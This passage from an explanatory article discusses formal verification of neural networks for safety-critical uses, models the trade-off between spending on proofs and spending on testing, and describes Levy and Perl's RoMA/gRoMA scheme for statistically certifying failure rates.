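2. Prove that this follows from a property of the network's actual inputs and outputs. If the network receives distances of 0 to 30 metres as numbers from 0 to 1, for example, the range from 2 to 3 metres becomes 0.067 to 0.1.
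3. Prove that the network has that property.

The first step suits a proof language like Lean, so AI could greatly reduce the work it takes. Daggitt considers the third step infeasible in such languages, because networks are huge and have no meaningful parts to reason about separately. A specialised verifier has to do it, by computing bounds and splitting the problem into cases. AI may find better ways to do this, but the problem remains NP-complete, so some networks will probably remain impractical to verify.

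In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes avoiding the third step by using powerful networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then having AI turn these into conventional software with formal proofs. The company would deploy the software instead of the network. This could work well for a controller with a clear specification, but it helps much less with recognising pedestrians, which has no formal specification.

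An AI can suggest a property to prove or translate one from plain English, but someone still has to decide whether it covers the hazard. As proofs get cheaper, a larger share of the cost will come from making that decision and showing that the proof's assumptions hold in the real machine.

### When proof takes money from testing

Opponents fear that developers will cut testing to fund compulsory proofs. SHOLIS is somewhat reassuring because its developer, Praxis, was under a mandate and spent about 7 per cent of its effort on proofs and 37 per cent on testing. But Praxis specialised in this kind of work and did it willingly, so researchers would still need to compare other companies' testing budgets before and after a rule came into force.

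Formal verification can make a product more dangerous if it displaces testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product has 100 dangerous faults and testing finds 60 per cent of them, leaving 40. Proofs can remove 5 of the 100. If the developer moves resources from testing to the proofs, and testing then finds only 50 per cent of the other 95 faults, 47.5 remain on average, even though every proof is correct.

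Let p be the share of faults that proofs can remove and t the share that testing finds without them. Proofs reduce the number of remaining faults only if testing still finds more than

(t − p)/(1 − p)

of the rest.

| Faults that proofs can remove | Remaining if testing falls to 50% | Testing must still find more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 47.5 | 57.9% |
| 40 of 100 | 30 | 33.3% |

The calculation assumes that testing is as likely to find a provable fault as any other. If testing would have found all five provable faults, it was finding 55 of the other 95, or 57.9 per cent, and any reduction in that rate means fewer faults are found in total. If it would have missed all five, it was finding 60 of the other 95, or 63.2 per cent, and that rate can fall by about 5 percentage points before the total drops below 60. Proofs are therefore most valuable for faults that tests rarely find, such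 as a failure in a very narrow range of inputs.

Suppose, in the same example, that each extra pound spent on testing finds the same fraction of the remaining faults. With 5 provable faults, the developer can then move at most 5.6 per cent of the testing budget to proofs before the product becomes more dangerous. With 40, the limit is about 56 per cent. This calculation counts all faults equally, but a single provable fault that could bring down an aircraft might justify moving far more.

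A proof about a small controller could resemble the case with 40 provable faults, while robustness certificates for a camera network are probably closer to the case with 5. A standard can reduce the danger by setting a minimum amount of testing that a proof cannot replace. The developer then has to find extra money for the proof instead of cutting tests, which makes the product more expensive.

### Certifying a failure rate instead

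Money spent on formal verification could instead pay for larger tests with an official pass mark. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage scheme for this. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and defines the disturbances that the system must withstand. The developer then uses sampling to estimate an upper limit on the system's failure probability, and the system passes if that limit is no higher than the authority's figure.

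A program called RoMA makes many randomly altered copies of each sampled image and, for each copy, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label. It checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary, and uses that distribution to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong label would cross a set threshold. A second program, gRoMA, averages the results over many images of one category, such as pedestrians, and adds a margin for sampling error.

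The scheme has advantages over compulsory proof. It works on networks of any size and does not need their weights, so an outside body can repeat the test. After an update, the developer only has to sample again. The authority also has to state publicly how much risk is acceptable, which it could avoid doing under a rule requiring proof of robustness. On the ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1 per cent and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

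That accuracy is good enough if the acceptable failure rate is 5 per cent, but Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic braking system with a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They note that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality. For a margin m and 99 per cent confidence, the number of images is

n = ln(100)/(2m²).

A margin of one percentage point requires about 23,000 images, and a margin of 10⁻⁹ requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take more than 70 million years at 1,000 images a second. Other statistical methods need far fewer images. The units also differ, because the target is per hour while the program measures failures per altered image, and a camera can supply 100,000 images an hour. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and did not certify a real one.

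The scheme also shares some weaknesses with proofs of local robustness. It starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly, so a pedestrian whom the network misses in the undisturbed image does not count as a failure. Its disturbances are random, so it does not measure resistance to an attacker. The formal guarantee holds only if the confidence values follow a normal distribution, and they often did not when the disturbances were typing errors in text for language models. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until the values fit, and flagging whatever the certificate then leaves out. A developer could misuse this, just as it could shrink a proof's input set, so the authority would have to approve every change to the range.
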